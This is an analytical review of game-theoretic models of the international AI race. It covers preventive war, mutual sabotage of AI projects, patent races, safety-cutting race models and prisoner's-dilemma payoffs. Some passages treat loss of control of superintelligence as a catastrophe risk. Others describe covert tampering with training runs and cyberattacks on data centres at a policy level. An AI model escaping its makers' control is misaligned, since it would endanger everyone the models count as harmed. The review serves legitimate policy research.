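Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), names two conditions for the AI race to cause conflict. The race has to give leaders a motive for using force that they would otherwise lack, and deterrence has to fail, meaning that they expect force to work and its consequences to be acceptable. Most writing on the subject concentrates on motive, but Mueller thinks deterrence deserves more attention because states have plenty of motives for war and still rarely fight.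 He also doubts that China has the motive. Its leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then make better use of the technology themselves, in which case they would want to spy on American laboratories rather than attack them.

Fearon, whose 1995 article began this line of work, doubts that AI will cause a large enough shift in power between nuclear-armed states. In his chapter of the same collection, he argues that a state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is too dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones or large its economy. North Korea, with about 7 percent of America's population, is quite secure against invasion. To invade such a state safely, a leader in AI would need to destroy all its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop them all in flight. The surprise attack would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse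 together, and an enemy facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle its bombs in or send them under water. In the terms of the worked example, a nuclear-armed laggard's chance of keeping what it values most stays well above zero.

Fearon's argument is convincing about conquest, but it applies much less to what states are competing for in AI, since nobody would threaten nuclear war to keep a share of the chip market or a say in technical standards. It is therefore a stronger argument against armed attack than against the milder steps.

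Leaders also act on what they expect AI to do, which may differ from what it can really do. Mueller stresses this, and advises a government that leads the race not to oversell the military potential of AGI to a nervous rival. The newsletter Import AI, discussing Burdette and Demelash's work, described an awkward choice for people who advise governments. If they persuade officials that AI will transform the world, they may also persuade them that a preventive attack is worth considering.

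### Why the riser does not hold back

A rising state that foresees this war could avoid it by limiting its own rise. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why it doesn't. In the worked example, suppose the riser limits its strength so that the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 0.35. The declining side then accepts a deal worth 3, and the riser keeps 7. Without the limit there is a war and the riser expects only 5, so it does better by holding back.

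Chadefaux makes this point with a model in which two states bargain by making offers that divide both a territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. He proves that war never happens in this model, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. A state that gives up resources today is weaker tomorrow, so the other state does not have to trust it. A large shift in power therefore cannot be enough to explain a war, and something must also have stopped the two sides from bargaining over power.

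States do sometimes bargain this way. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept the French navy at two thirds the size of the British one to avoid provoking an attack. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 the United States, the fastest-growing naval power, accepted limits under which it scrapped ships it had already built. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put French and German coal and steel production under a common authority, which let Germany's economy grow while giving France early warning if Germany began to rearm. People who want international monitoring of AI chips hope for something similar. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is much more common than the record shows, since a state that expects a larger fleet to cause trouble may quietly decide not to build one.

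He also explains when it fails, and AI fits most of his exceptions uncomfortably well.

- **The sources of power are also the benefits.** A state can scrap a battleship without becoming poorer. If it gives up computing power, it loses economic growth as well as military strength. Chadefaux finds that war is then possible if the two sides value the future differently, because an impatient riser will not make large sacrifices today.
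- **Power comes in lumps.** Nobody can give up half of a first nuclear weapon. If one training run produces a decisive capability, there may be no halfway point at which both sides feel safe.
- **Other rivals are watching.** A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival is also weaker against the rest. The same goes for a company with several close competitors.
- **Domestic politics gets in the way.** A would-be assassin attacked Japan's prime minister in 1930 after he signed a follow-up to the Washington treaty. A later government may also drop the policy.

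Chadefaux guesses that differences in patience are most dangerous when a declining autocracy, which can think far ahead, faces a rising democracy, which wants its benefits now. That describes the present rivalry between America and China if America is pulling away. But he warns that nobody can observe how patient a government is, so this remains a conjecture.

His model also assumes that each side can see how strong the other is. This is harder with AI than with warships, because the same data centre can serve customers one month and train a military system the next. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this dual use makes AI especially unsuited to arms control, because inspectors would have to see so much that they would expose the inspected state's secrets.

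### Restraint under threat of sabotage

If the rising actor will not hold back by choice, its rivals might force it to. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that this will happen without any treaty. Their premise is that no great power will accept another's attempt to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that loses control of the system endangers everyone, and one that keeps control can dominate everyone else, so the states left behind have reason to wreck the project before it is finished.

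Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state's options against a rival's AI project range from spying to covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is close to hopeless. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could still sabotage it during construction. A state that understands this will not bid for dominance, so its rivals will not have to carry out the threat.

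This turns the laggard's side of the worked example into a policy. The laggard threatens to act before the shift, and the leader avoids the attack by limiting the shift, as Chadefaux would advise. To keep the standoff from escalating out of control, Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that each side make clear what it would do at each stage, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They also propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, an agreement modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

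Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats and extends the objections he and two RAND colleagues had made to the idea. He doubts that either country could carry out the threat, because neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. The threat may also fail to deter, because a state that reaches superintelligence quickly enough could use it to block the attack. Worst of all, both sides would watch each other with near paranoia, ready to strike on ambiguous evidence.

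The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker than the others because it applies to missile strikes on a whole industry, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to rely mainly on hacking and insiders, and to aim at particular projects. The lack of a clear threshold is a much harder objection to answer. In the worked example, both sides know exactly when the shift will come and how large it will be, but a government watching a real rival would know neither. It might wait for certainty and act too late, or act early and start a conflict over a training run that would have produced an ordinary model.

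Mazarr also objects that the Cold War analogy is backwards, because mutual sabotage depends on striking first. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, so neither had to hurry.

These objections stem from a disagreement about how AI will develop. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a sudden leap, in which AI systems take over AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and any practical advantage. The pace matters because, in the worked example, the same fall from 0.4 to 0.1 caused a war when it happened at once but not when it took six periods. If Mazarr is right about the pace, there will usually be time for a bargain, and threats of sabotage would create a danger that did not exist before. In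 early 2026, before the alarm in Washington in July, he also wrote that neither government seemed to expect a sudden defeat. Washington assumed that it could stay ahead, and most Chinese experts saw a long competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as inventing it.

He proposes that the two states promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, keep up with each other's progress, and protect what they have by dispersing, hiding and hardening it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to concentrate on surviving whatever happens rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

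RAND's analysts want to harden the data centres that Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave exposed. The bargaining model partly supports both positions. A well-protected leader is hard to sabotage, so a laggard gains less by trying. But protection takes years to build, and in the meantime the laggard can see its best chance for sabotage disappearing. Hardening is therefore safest when it is already finished, or when it starts long before anyone expects a decisive lead.

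### Can a leader promise not to use its power?

Another approach is to convince the others that the leader will not use its power to destroy them, without limiting that power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. Patell and Guest argue that other governments may fear a decisive AI advantage enough to take extreme action, but they do not claim that AI will give anyone such an advantage.

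A promise alone isn't enough, because it has to hold after the shift in power, when nobody can enforce it. Patell and Guest add that a different government may have to keep it, and that even the same officials may change once they have overwhelming power.

States often show that they are serious by giving something up or putting something at risk, but Patell and Guest find that the usual ways of doing so work badly here. Spending money up front doesn't show that a state is peaceful, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to spend money on keeping the peace while it builds its advantage. Public pledges put a government's reputation at risk, but a state that is about to dominate the world may not care about its reputation, and American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

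A deposit that the state loses if it breaks its word is more promising. In the worked example, the riser has to leave the declining side about 2.2 of the 10 units from the second period on, so a deposit worth more than 2.2 would make keeping the promise the better choice. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after an act of American aggression. But AI might make the United States so rich, and domination so profitable, that no deposit it would agree to today would still matter.

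It could also try to make aggression impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Nobody can yet make models refuse reliably. Even if someone could, a rival would have to be sure that there was no secret model without the safeguard, and that the safe model would not help to build an unsafe successor. Patell and Guest also consider more modest measures, such as writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how models should behave, or giving Congress more control over first strikes, but they regard these as useful only in combination.

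They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which the rival is unsure what will happen. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone. In the worked example, suppose the declining side thinks its chances will either fall to 0.1 or stay as they are. It then prefers peace as long as it puts the probability of the fall below about 26 percent. A government that gave each of these three things a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones, would put the probability of all three at 22 percent and would not attack. At 65 percent each, the total is 27 percent and it would. Slightly reassuring a rival can therefore be enough to keep the peace, while a little loose talk about domination can be enough to make it attack.

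Patell and Guest treat the United States as the side that is pulling ahead. If the United States instead fears decline, the reassurance has to come from China. Chinese developers that release open weights already provide some, perhaps unintentionally, since a Chinese lead in published models would be hard to exploit. But they can stop publishing at any time, and they would have the most reason to stop just as they moved ahead.

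## Race models: whether the leader or the laggard pushes harder

Bargaining models explain when a state might use force against a rival that is pulling ahead. But much of the rivalry in AI is a race, with each side trying to reach a goal first. A side can go faster by putting in more effort, such as buying more chips, or by taking more risk, such as shortening its safety tests. These are the two least hostile steps on the scale of escalation, and race models mostly leave out the more hostile ones.

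Whether the leader or the laggard pushes harder depends on whether pushing means making more effort or taking more risk. Effort is expensive for the side that makes it, so a laggard with little hope of winning saves money by giving up. Taking risks requires little spending at the time, and others share the harm if it ends in disaster. A laggard that no longer thinks it worth spending more may therefore still be willing to take risks.

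### Who spends more in a patent race

Economists have studied effort since the 1980s with models of patent races, in which firms compete to make a discovery and the winner gets an exclusive right to it. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modelled a race in which progress depends partly on luck. They found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap between them narrows.

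The reason is easiest to see in a two-stage race, which Grossman and Shapiro (1987) analysed in *Dynamic R&D Competition* with the same result. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and that, net of the money a firm still has to spend, being one stage ahead is worth 62, being level with one stage to go is worth 33, and being one stage behind is worth 8. The leader gains 38 by finishing its next stage, because that wins the prize. The follower gains only 25, because its next stage merely brings it level. If the follower does catch up, each firm stands to gain 67 from the last stage, so both spend much more than before.

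If luck plays no part, even a tiny lead can end the race. The follower knows that the leader will do whatever it takes to stay ahead, so it drops out and saves its money. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* predicts vigorous competition instead when the follower has a chance to jump ahead.

The follower can also spend more than the leader. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of this literature, describes a model by Ulrich Doraszelski in which past research keeps raising a firm's chance of a discovery. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can then rely on it and do less research, while the follower works harder to catch up. If extra experience brings diminishing returns, the follower always spends more. AI developers accumulate knowledge in this way, but nobody has shown whether its returns diminish.

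### Incumbents and entrants

A firm can also lead by already earning money from the existing technology. Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that such an incumbent would outspend a newcomer. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year, and a new technology would raise that to 12. If an entrant gets the technology first, the two firms will compete, with the incumbent earning 3 a year and the entrant 4. Being first is worth 12 − 3 = 9 a year to the incumbent but only 4 to the entrant.

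This argument assumes that the firm that spends most is sure to win, and that the old technology can still compete with the new one. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, made discovery uncertain and reached the opposite conclusion. Her result is clearest when the new technology makes the old one worthless. Suppose the incumbent earns 10 a year from the old technology, and whoever invents the new one will earn 20 a year. The entrant gains 20 by inventing it. The incumbent would also gain 20 if the entrant were otherwise certain to succeed, but only 10 if the entrant were certain to fail, because it would be replacing its own product. When the outcome is uncertain, the incumbent's gain is somewhere in between, so it invests less than the entrant.

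Gilbert notes that if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, an incumbent may invest more than twice as much as an entrant even when discovery is uncertain. Etro finds in *Innovation by Leaders* that the incumbent also invests more if it can commit to its spending first and anyone is free to enter the race. A developer that signs contracts for huge data centres years in advance might be making such a commitment.

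Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that Gilbert and Newbery's result also depends on firms being unable to sell their patents. If they can sell, the firm that can develop the technology most efficiently wins the race, and the monopolist can buy the patent afterwards. AI companies can license models or buy each other, but rival governments would be very unlikely to sell each other a decisive military technology, so the assumption that winners can't sell fits states better than companies.

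Evidence from other industries mostly suggests that challengers push harder than leaders. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied makers of hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998. Incumbents had lower costs and strong reasons to get ahead of entrants, yet they adopted new products later. The fear of taking sales from their own old products explained at least 51 percent of the delay. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) lists three other studies in which firms that were behind tried to catch up. *Racing with uncertainty*, a patent race experiment that took its title from Harris and Vickers, tested behaviour in the laboratory, where nobody has an old product to protect. It found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind.

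The fear of making one's own product obsolete is probably weaker in AI. Several developers compete closely, so a company that holds back a better model to protect its old one will soon lose those sales anyway. Among states, the leader resembles Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent, because a rival's breakthrough would end its privileged position. But this gives the leader a stronger motive than the challenger only if sharing the lead destroys some of the value. If the two states are dividing a fixed amount of influence, the leader would lose exactly as much as the challenger would gain.

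### How a lead pays for safety

Patent races have losers, but nobody worries that the winner's discovery will kill them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016, added that danger and started the line of race models used in AI safety. Each team has a capability, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

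score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If its safety is 0.7, it succeeds 70 percent of the time and causes a disaster the other 30 percent. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity toward the rival. With enmity of 0, it values a rival's success as much as its own, and with enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

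When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose its lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and it chooses a safety level of 0.6. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the laggard would cut corners. To prevent this, the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.4. The laggard could then win only by going below 0.2, and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it no longer gains by overtaking. In general,

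leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. In this example a lead of 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe. With no lead at all, neither team would take any precautions.

The laggard takes even more risk than the leader. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the laggard's safety equals the leader's multiplied by 1 minus enmity, so here the laggard's safety is 0.2 and the leader's is 0.4. But the highest score always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so the laggard still loses, and its risk-taking does harm only by forcing the leader to be less careful.

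It is hard to believe that disaster is certain when the two sides are evenly matched. That result follows from the assumption that the slightest advantage decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by adding luck. In their model, a side with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's might win 52 percent of the time in one race and 99 percent in another, depending on how much a small lead matters. When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to improve a side's chances, and both sides usually take less risk.

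What the teams know also affects who takes the risks. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones are the least careful, because they expect to lose otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, strong teams also take risks when a rival is close. Take two teams with enmity of 1 whose capabilities could be anything from 0 to 2. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if the teams know neither capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead is highly decisive.

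Parity is not always the most dangerous point. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), each side can wait until it understands a technology better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners while it is behind, because it has a realistic chance of winning only if it gambles. The shared risk then falls once it catches up.

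### Four outcomes for two states

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster can at worst wipe out the value of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let a disaster be many times as bad, as it would be if an uncontrolled superintelligence killed everyone. They ask whether two self-interested states might then choose to pause. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

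Four quantities describe the race.

- **The capability gap** is the frontrunner's advantage in things like computing power, research progress and wealth.
- **The winner's advantage** runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled AI** is the harm to each side if the winner loses control, measured against a safe win worth 1.
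- **Technological uncertainty** determines how much luck matters. The higher it is, the less a given lead improves a state's chance of winning.

In the model, each state either races or pauses, which leads to four possible outcomes. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing catastrophe, while pausing carries no such risk.

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, because a catastrophe would be so bad that racing isn't worth the risk.
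- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

### A small gap and a large one

The formulas in the appendix show why the size of the gap matters so much. Set the winner's advantage at 1, the cost of uncontrolled AI at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1. A safe win is then worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −1. A state that races and wins can expect 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, while the loser can expect −0.15. When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

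1 / (1 + exp(−gap / uncertainty))

which is 55 percent for a gap of 0.02 and 95 percent for a gap of 0.3. Racing while the other side pauses helps a state as much as an extra 0.15 of capability. The table gives the payoffs that follow.

| Choices | Gap 0.02: frontrunner | Gap 0.02: laggard | Gap 0.3: frontrunner | Gap 0.3: laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
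| Only the laggard races | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Only the frontrunner races | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.69 | −0.14 |
| Both race | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.66 | −0.11 |

When the gap is small, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the laggard pauses, the frontrunner gets 0.59 by racing and 0.55 by pausing. If the laggard races, the frontrunner gets 0.32 by racing and 0.10 by pausing. Both states therefore race, and the outcome is Preemption, even though both would be better off if both paused. The 0.15 that a state gains by racing is much larger than the gap, so whichever state raced alone would become the clear favourite.

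At the large gap, racing closes only half of the laggard's deficit. The frontrunner still wins 82 percent of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. Racing would raise that to 95 percent, but each win would then carry a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so the frontrunner prefers to pause. The laggard's chance of winning is less than 5 percent if it also pauses and 18 percent if it races, so it races, and the outcome is Subversion.

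A laggard's eagerness to gamble doesn't reliably indicate how much danger it creates. The laggard is the reckless side in Subversion, but the world is much safer than in Preemption. A catastrophe requires the laggard both to win and to lose control, and the probability of that is less than 3 percent, compared with a 15 percent probability of catastrophe when both states race.

With these values, the frontrunner stops pausing when the gap falls below about 0.22. Between about 0.05 and 0.22, it would still pause if the laggard did too, but the laggard won't, so the frontrunner races only because the laggard does. This would be hard to tell from the outside, since both would be racing.

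At the small gap, a joint pause becomes possible once the severity of a catastrophe reaches about 1.85, but until it reaches about 7.9, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. At the large gap, the frontrunner pauses anyway, but the laggard won't join it until the severity reaches 3.9. The distant laggard is harder to persuade because racing nearly quadruples its chance of winning, but less than doubles the chance of a laggard that is almost level.

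Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as very damaging. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government puts the damage at twice the value of winning, let alone eight times. Founding an institute is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a chance to win.

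### Testing the assumptions

Pausing in this model amounts to developing slowly with complete safety, because one state eventually wins even when both pause. A frontrunner that stopped altogether would give up its 82 percent chance of winning and would find Subversion much less attractive.

The results depend on the fixed 15 percent risk. Roussel and colleagues chose it after looking at surveys of researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. The surveys support assuming a substantial risk, but not 15 percent in particular. If racing carries a 5 percent risk and nothing else changes, the outcomes at both gaps stay the same. At 30 percent, both states now race at the large gap, while at the small gap they can both pause if they trust each other.

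This reversal happens because the model ties speed to risk, so a state that takes twice the risk gets twice the boost. At 30 percent risk, the boost equals the gap of 0.3, and a frontrunner that paused would have only an even chance against a racing laggard. In reality, some slow safety tests may prevent little harm, while some quick ones may prevent a great deal. To judge whether a frontrunner can take precautions without losing too much ground, knowing how much time they take would be more useful than another estimate of the overall risk.

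Luck also matters. If uncertainty rises from 0.1 to 0.2, with the risk back at 15 percent, the small gap produces Trust instead of Preemption because neither state can be confident that racing will win.

States also rarely know how far ahead or behind they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s as an example. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. The United States had led in numbers but behaved like a laggard. An AI developer that overestimates a rival's secret project could make the same mistake.

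Treating the race as one between two states leaves out the competition inside each country. In the earlier example with capabilities from 0 to 2 and public information, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model from 42 to 67 percent. A country can also be far ahead of its foreign rival while its leading company has almost no lead over the next one, so Subversion between the two governments could coexist with Preemption among the frontrunner's companies unless their government made them all slow down.

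The all-or-nothing choice between racing and pausing matters less. Armstrong and colleagues' model allows any level of safety, and there too the leader is completely careful when its lead is large enough, while the laggard is not. Allowing choices in between would mainly make the switch from pausing to racing more gradual. Roussel and colleagues suggest that a state might sometimes do best by continuing development with more safety work.

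Both risk models also assume that a catastrophe harms everyone. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, instead study developers who lose only their own gains when their carelessness leads to disaster. If skipping safety makes a developer one and a half times as fast and the prize for finishing first is very large, careless developers tend to crowd out careful ones unless the risk of disaster exceeds about 78 percent. The careless developers reach the prize first, and developers copy whoever is doing best.

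Roussel and colleagues' model also leaves out the expense of racing. The only downside is the added risk, so even a laggard with almost no chance races. In a patent race, that laggard would have to pay for the attempt and might drop out. Frontier AI requires very expensive computing, so a distant laggard is more likely to give up than the model implies. The model fits much better when a laggard already has the chips and could gain time by skipping tests.

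The models of risk also depend more on an actor's current position than on its trend. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.3 pauses whether that lead is growing or about to vanish, because the states choose only once. A frontrunner that expected its lead to shrink to 0.1 might race now to finish while still ahead. A laggard that expected to catch up safely might wait, as it sometimes does in Stafford and colleagues' model. Adding trends could therefore make a declining leader more reckless and a rising laggard more patient, as the bargaining theory of war would predict.

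## How the division of the gains changes the race

States and companies can reduce the winner's advantage, which most race models treat as fixed, by trading, publishing their research or agreeing in advance to share the income from advanced AI. A smaller advantage weakens the motive to race, but the side that expects to win would give up the most by sharing, and some states may object to any deal that helps a rival more than it helps them.

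### When a rival's larger gain matters

Political scientists argued about such deals in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Neoliberal institutionalists held that states care mostly about their own (absolute) gains, so they can often cooperate even without a world government. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, answered on behalf of the realists, who think that states put their security first. A partner that gains more today may use the difference against them tomorrow, so a state may refuse a deal that would make it richer. Grieco put this in a formula:

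value of a deal = own gain − k × (partner's gain − own gain)

Here k is the state's sensitivity to gaps. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout 1992) works through a deal that gives one state 25 and its partner 60. Suppose that in this deal the leader sells AI chips to the challenger, and that both get 0 without a deal.

| Leader's sensitivity (k) | Leader's gain | Challenger's gain | Value of the deal to the leader | Leader's decision |
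|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 60 | 25 | Accept |
| 0.7 | 25 | 60 | 0.5 | Just accept |
| 1 | 25 | 60 | −10 | Refuse |

In the last row, the leader refuses a deal that would benefit both sides. Under the formula, the side that gains less is the obstacle to a deal, whether it is ahead or behind.

Lieshout objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. Suppose if the leader refuses, it loses 5 in sales and the challenger gains 10 by building its own chip industry. With k at 1, refusing is worth −5 − 15 = −20 to the leader, so selling, at −10, is better. People who want the United States to keep selling chips to China make much the same argument.

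Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors but found that they matter much less among three or more. Suppose the leader worries equally about its partner in the deal and a second rival outside it. The leader falls 35 behind its partner but moves 25 ahead of the other rival. Its average relative loss is only 5, so even with k at 1 the deal is worth 20 to the leader.

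In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal offered a further proof that did not depend on them. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003), Mosher still thinks the result depends on two hidden and inaccurate assumptions. Even if Snidal is right, his result gives little reassurance about the United States and China, which are close to the two-actor case. It applies better to the ten or so leading companies.

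The formula also doesn't explain why a state is sensitive to gaps. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) traces the concern to a state's circumstances rather than its preferences. A partner's larger gain is dangerous if the partner can use it to attack without unacceptable losses. If the losses from using force would be too great, the state can take its 25 and ignore the gap. Grieco thought this left out other sources of sensitivity. Still, Powell's argument suggests that two nuclear powers should worry less about unequal gains from ordinary trade than about chips or models that would let one sabotage the other with little loss to itself.

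### When racing pays

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would hold back in a race to develop AGI. In their model, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One country is certain to develop AGI, and both benefit, but the country that develops it first benefits more. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, while a country that accelerates alone has a better chance. If either accelerates, both suffer an added harm, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

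Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and that a country accelerating alone has a 75 percent chance of being first. The table gives the expected payoffs.

| Choices | Shared cost of 15 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 65 for it, 25 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 45 each | 30 each |

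At a cost of 15, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and they end up with 45 each when they could have had 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 30, neither gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is stable if both expect it. Mutual racing is stable too, since a country whose rival accelerates gets 30 by following and only 10 by holding back. In general, accelerating is the better choice in all cases when

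added chance of winning × (value of being first − value of being second) > shared cost

The left side here is 0.25 × 80 = 20. However great the harm from racing, a country won't hold back against a rival that races, because in this model two racers do no more harm than one. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions to relax. If a second racer added danger, a country might prefer to hold back alone, as the frontrunner sometimes does in Roussel and colleagues' model.

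Timelines matter because both countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is 15, each country sticks to one pace, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. A country that accelerates alone is 20 − 15 = 5 better off once AGI arrives, but on average it first collects nine rounds of interim returns. It will hold back if its interim returns would be at least 0.56 higher per round than if it accelerated. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, the country collects interim returns for one round on average, and they would have to be at least 5 higher.

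Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to come soon. In their fixed-pace version, this is true only if caution has the higher payoff before AGI arrives. If faster releases win more customers, a long wait makes accelerating more attractive. With a shared cost of 30 and a 50 percent chance of AGI each round, restraint holds unless accelerating earns over 10 more per round. With a 10 percent chance, an extra 1.2 per round is enough to end restraint.

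Restraint is much easier if each country can see what the other did and respond. Suppose both hold back until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. The country that cheats then has better odds for only one round. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in that round, the advantage is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, but the race that follows leaves the country 15 worse off. Leaving interim returns aside, restraint fails only if AGI has more than a 75 percent chance of arriving in a single round. A round is in effect the time it takes to notice cheating, so fast and reliable monitoring can support restraint as much as a long timeline does.

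The two countries in the model are identical and agree about the dangers, so the model cannot directly show whether leaders or challengers push harder. But it is easy to make them differ. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may be focusing on applying AI and the United States on frontier models. Suppose China would therefore get 70 from being second. Accelerating alone would gain it 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, less than the shared cost of 15, so it would hold back if the United States did. The United States still gets only 20 from being second, so it accelerates, and China then follows.

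### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Some American writers want a crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs behind this proposal are also reasons to reject it. Supporters believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They also assume that governments understand this and put survival first. The paper accepts both beliefs for the sake of argument and derives three dangers from them.

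One danger is war, because a rival would have the motive for sabotage or attack that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The United States could avoid this if the rival did not understand what was coming, but then the rival would not be racing either. The United States could try to keep its project secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Strong security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the research has more reason to attack.

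The second danger is that the makers of a system that can defeat any army could lose control of it, which would be a disaster for them. Katzke and Futerman also think that an advantage becomes decisive only if capabilities improve very fast, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. The third danger is that whoever controls such a system could also overpower everyone else in their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

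They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, as in the RAND example with a cost of 30. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will, compared with more than 67 percent in the RAND example. Two races can therefore both be trust dilemmas but require different amounts of trust to avoid.

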